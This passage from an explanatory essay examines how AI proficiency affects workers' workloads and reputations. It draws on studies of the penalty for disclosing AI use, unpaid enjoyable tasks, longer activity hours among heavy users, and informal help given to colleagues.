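A proficient user generally has to tell people about her AI skill to get a better job or a raise, and that can count against her. In a second Atlassian study, 961 US knowledge workers read the same email summarising a business proposal, and some also saw a short note saying that the colleague who wrote it had used AI. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also says they rated the colleague "10x lazier", but it doesn't publish the starting number, and a very small one can produce a ratio like that.

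Readers were somewhat more likely to recommend the colleague when the note said that AI had helped to support the team and the client (51%) than when it said that AI had saved the colleague time (43%). Readers from companies that celebrate AI use hardly rated AI users as lazier.

Reif, Larrick and Soll reached similar results in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*. In an experiment with 1,203 people, participants judged employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with 1,746 people, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did. The later published version covers four experiments and more than 4,400 participants, according to PsyPost. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code and rated its author's competence 9%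 lower when they believed AI had helped. This penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Some workers use AI less to avoid such judgments. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which some workers knew that their evaluators could see how much they relied on AI recommendations. These workers relied on AI less, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the evaluators were supposed to consider only accuracy. Other workers keep quiet about using AI. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker whose managers came to assume that AI had produced all his good work, which he thinks stalled a promotion.

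These penalties may reduce only the desirable work that goes to proficient users. Atlassian asked about a high-visibility project, which an ambitious clerk would want, while the managers in Bae and Woolley's study were assigning paperwork. A manager who thinks AI does most of a clerk's job might pass her over for the project but still give her the paperwork, assuming she has time to spare. None of the experiments tested both kinds of task, so this is a guess.

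### Taking on work by choice

Proficient users may also end up with more work because they enjoy it. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models workers who enjoy some of their tasks and spend unpaid time on them. The jobs in the model are "O-ring" jobs, in which poor work on any one task can spoil the whole result.

Suppose a clerk enjoys using AI to design new forms and would happily spend 8 hours a week on it, but the records office wants only 5. If the office pays her for 5 hours, she will work another 3 unpaid. The office could get 10 hours by paying for 10, but it can't get fewer than 8, because a paid minimum doesn't stop her from doing more.

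In Gans's model, the 3 unpaid hours don't save the office money, because the same mix of tasks costs the employer the same whether it pays for every hour or only for the minimum. This is probably because somebody who enjoys part of a job will accept a lower rate for the whole of it. If the clerk's other tasks take 32 hours, the office could pay her £925 either as £25 an hour for 37 hours or as about £23.13 an hour for all 40.

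The office may therefore want to automate the forms, even if the machine is no better at them than she is, to limit the time she spends on them. Gans calls this a containment motive. Paying her a salary for a fixed mix of all her tasks would remove the problem.

Payroll data can't fully measure this extra work, because people can work different amounts of time for the same paid hours. Such voluntary work fits the technology company that Ranganathan and Ye observed, but Gans's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how common these tasks are in offices. Clerks with a queue of cases probably have fewer such tasks than designers do.

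Work that somebody chooses isn't necessarily a burden. Suh and Oh point out that people can gain from AI without working less, if it lets them replace dull tasks with more fulfilling ones. If a clerk designs forms in the time she used to spend on routine letters, her workload is the same and her job is better. Her workload grows only if she designs the forms and still writes the letters.

### Heavy users work longer days

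ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, analysed the computer activity of more than 9,100 employees between April and September. Futurism's *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (2026) reports that heavy AI users were active for 8.4 to 9.1 hours a day and non-users for 7.6, a difference of up to 90 minutes.

The comparison doesn't show that AI lengthened anyone's working day, because people who spend more time at a computer have more opportunity to use AI, and people with too much work have more reason to. Heavy use is also a poor measure of skill, since a clerk who needs ten attempts to get a usable letter uses AI more than a clerk who needs one.

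Atlassian (2026) surveyed another 1,000 US knowledge workers in May and June about the scope of their jobs. The heaviest AI users were nearly twice as likely as others to take on work from other teams, and twice as likely to handle specialised tasks without an expert. This supports the idea that frequent users take on more kinds of task. However, 92% of all respondents said their responsibilities had grown beyond their job description in the past year, a share so high that the answers may reflect a general feeling of being busy. People whose jobs were already growing may also have turned to AI to cope.

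The heaviest AI users also reported spending the most time on oversight and directing work. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* predicts that the most effective users will be those who set goals and design how people and agents share the work, rather than those who do more things faster. Microsoft sells such agents, but if the prediction is right, the number of cases workers finish will become a less reliable measure of their proficiency and workload.

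### Helping colleagues with AI

Proficient users can also take on work that no manager assigns. For example, a colleague might ask a faster clerk why the AI keeps misreading a scanned form, then ask her to fix the letter it produced. Engineers at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied gave this kind of help, which Isarta describes as an invisible addition to their workload. In the Hubstaff poll, 45% of AI users said they spent at least an hour a week reviewing or fixing colleagues' AI-assisted work. The published figures don't show whether the most proficient users did more of this than others.

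Training a colleague can reduce the workload of both people. Suppose the faster clerk spends an hour teaching the slower one, whose time per case falls from 12 minutes to 9. If they split the 90 cases so that both work equal hours, each now works 5.4 hours instead of 6, and they recover the hour each spent on the lesson within two weeks. If the faster clerk instead spends an hour every week fixing her colleague's drafts, neither gets faster, and if the manager still expects 60 cases from the faster clerk, she works 7 hours instead of 6.

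AI may also reduce the demand for colleagues' help. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that people who use AI for work tasks become less inclined to ask colleagues for help. The paper suggests that the effect could grow as AI improves, and speculates that people used to an endlessly agreeable chatbot may come to expect the same of colleagues. If the slower clerk became less inclined to ask for help, she would ask the AI about the scanned form instead of her colleague. But she may also stop asking about the refund rules, and the faster clerk would then discover her mistakes only when a customer complains.

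Broader jobs could, however, create more work for specialists. Atlassian advises companies not to let people take on unfamiliar work alone, and recommends short conversations with the specialists who normally do it, examples of good work and a channel for quick questions. This advice is sensible, but each conversation also takes up a specialist's time. Cha and colleagues call for research on how AI changes the work of supporting and maintaining relationships with coworkers, some of which goes unseen.

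Bae and Woolley suggest that managers keep a running tally of additional assignments and who received them. In the records office, a tally of formal assignments would include the meeting notes but not the hour the faster clerk spends on her colleague's drafts, unless someone recorded that help too.
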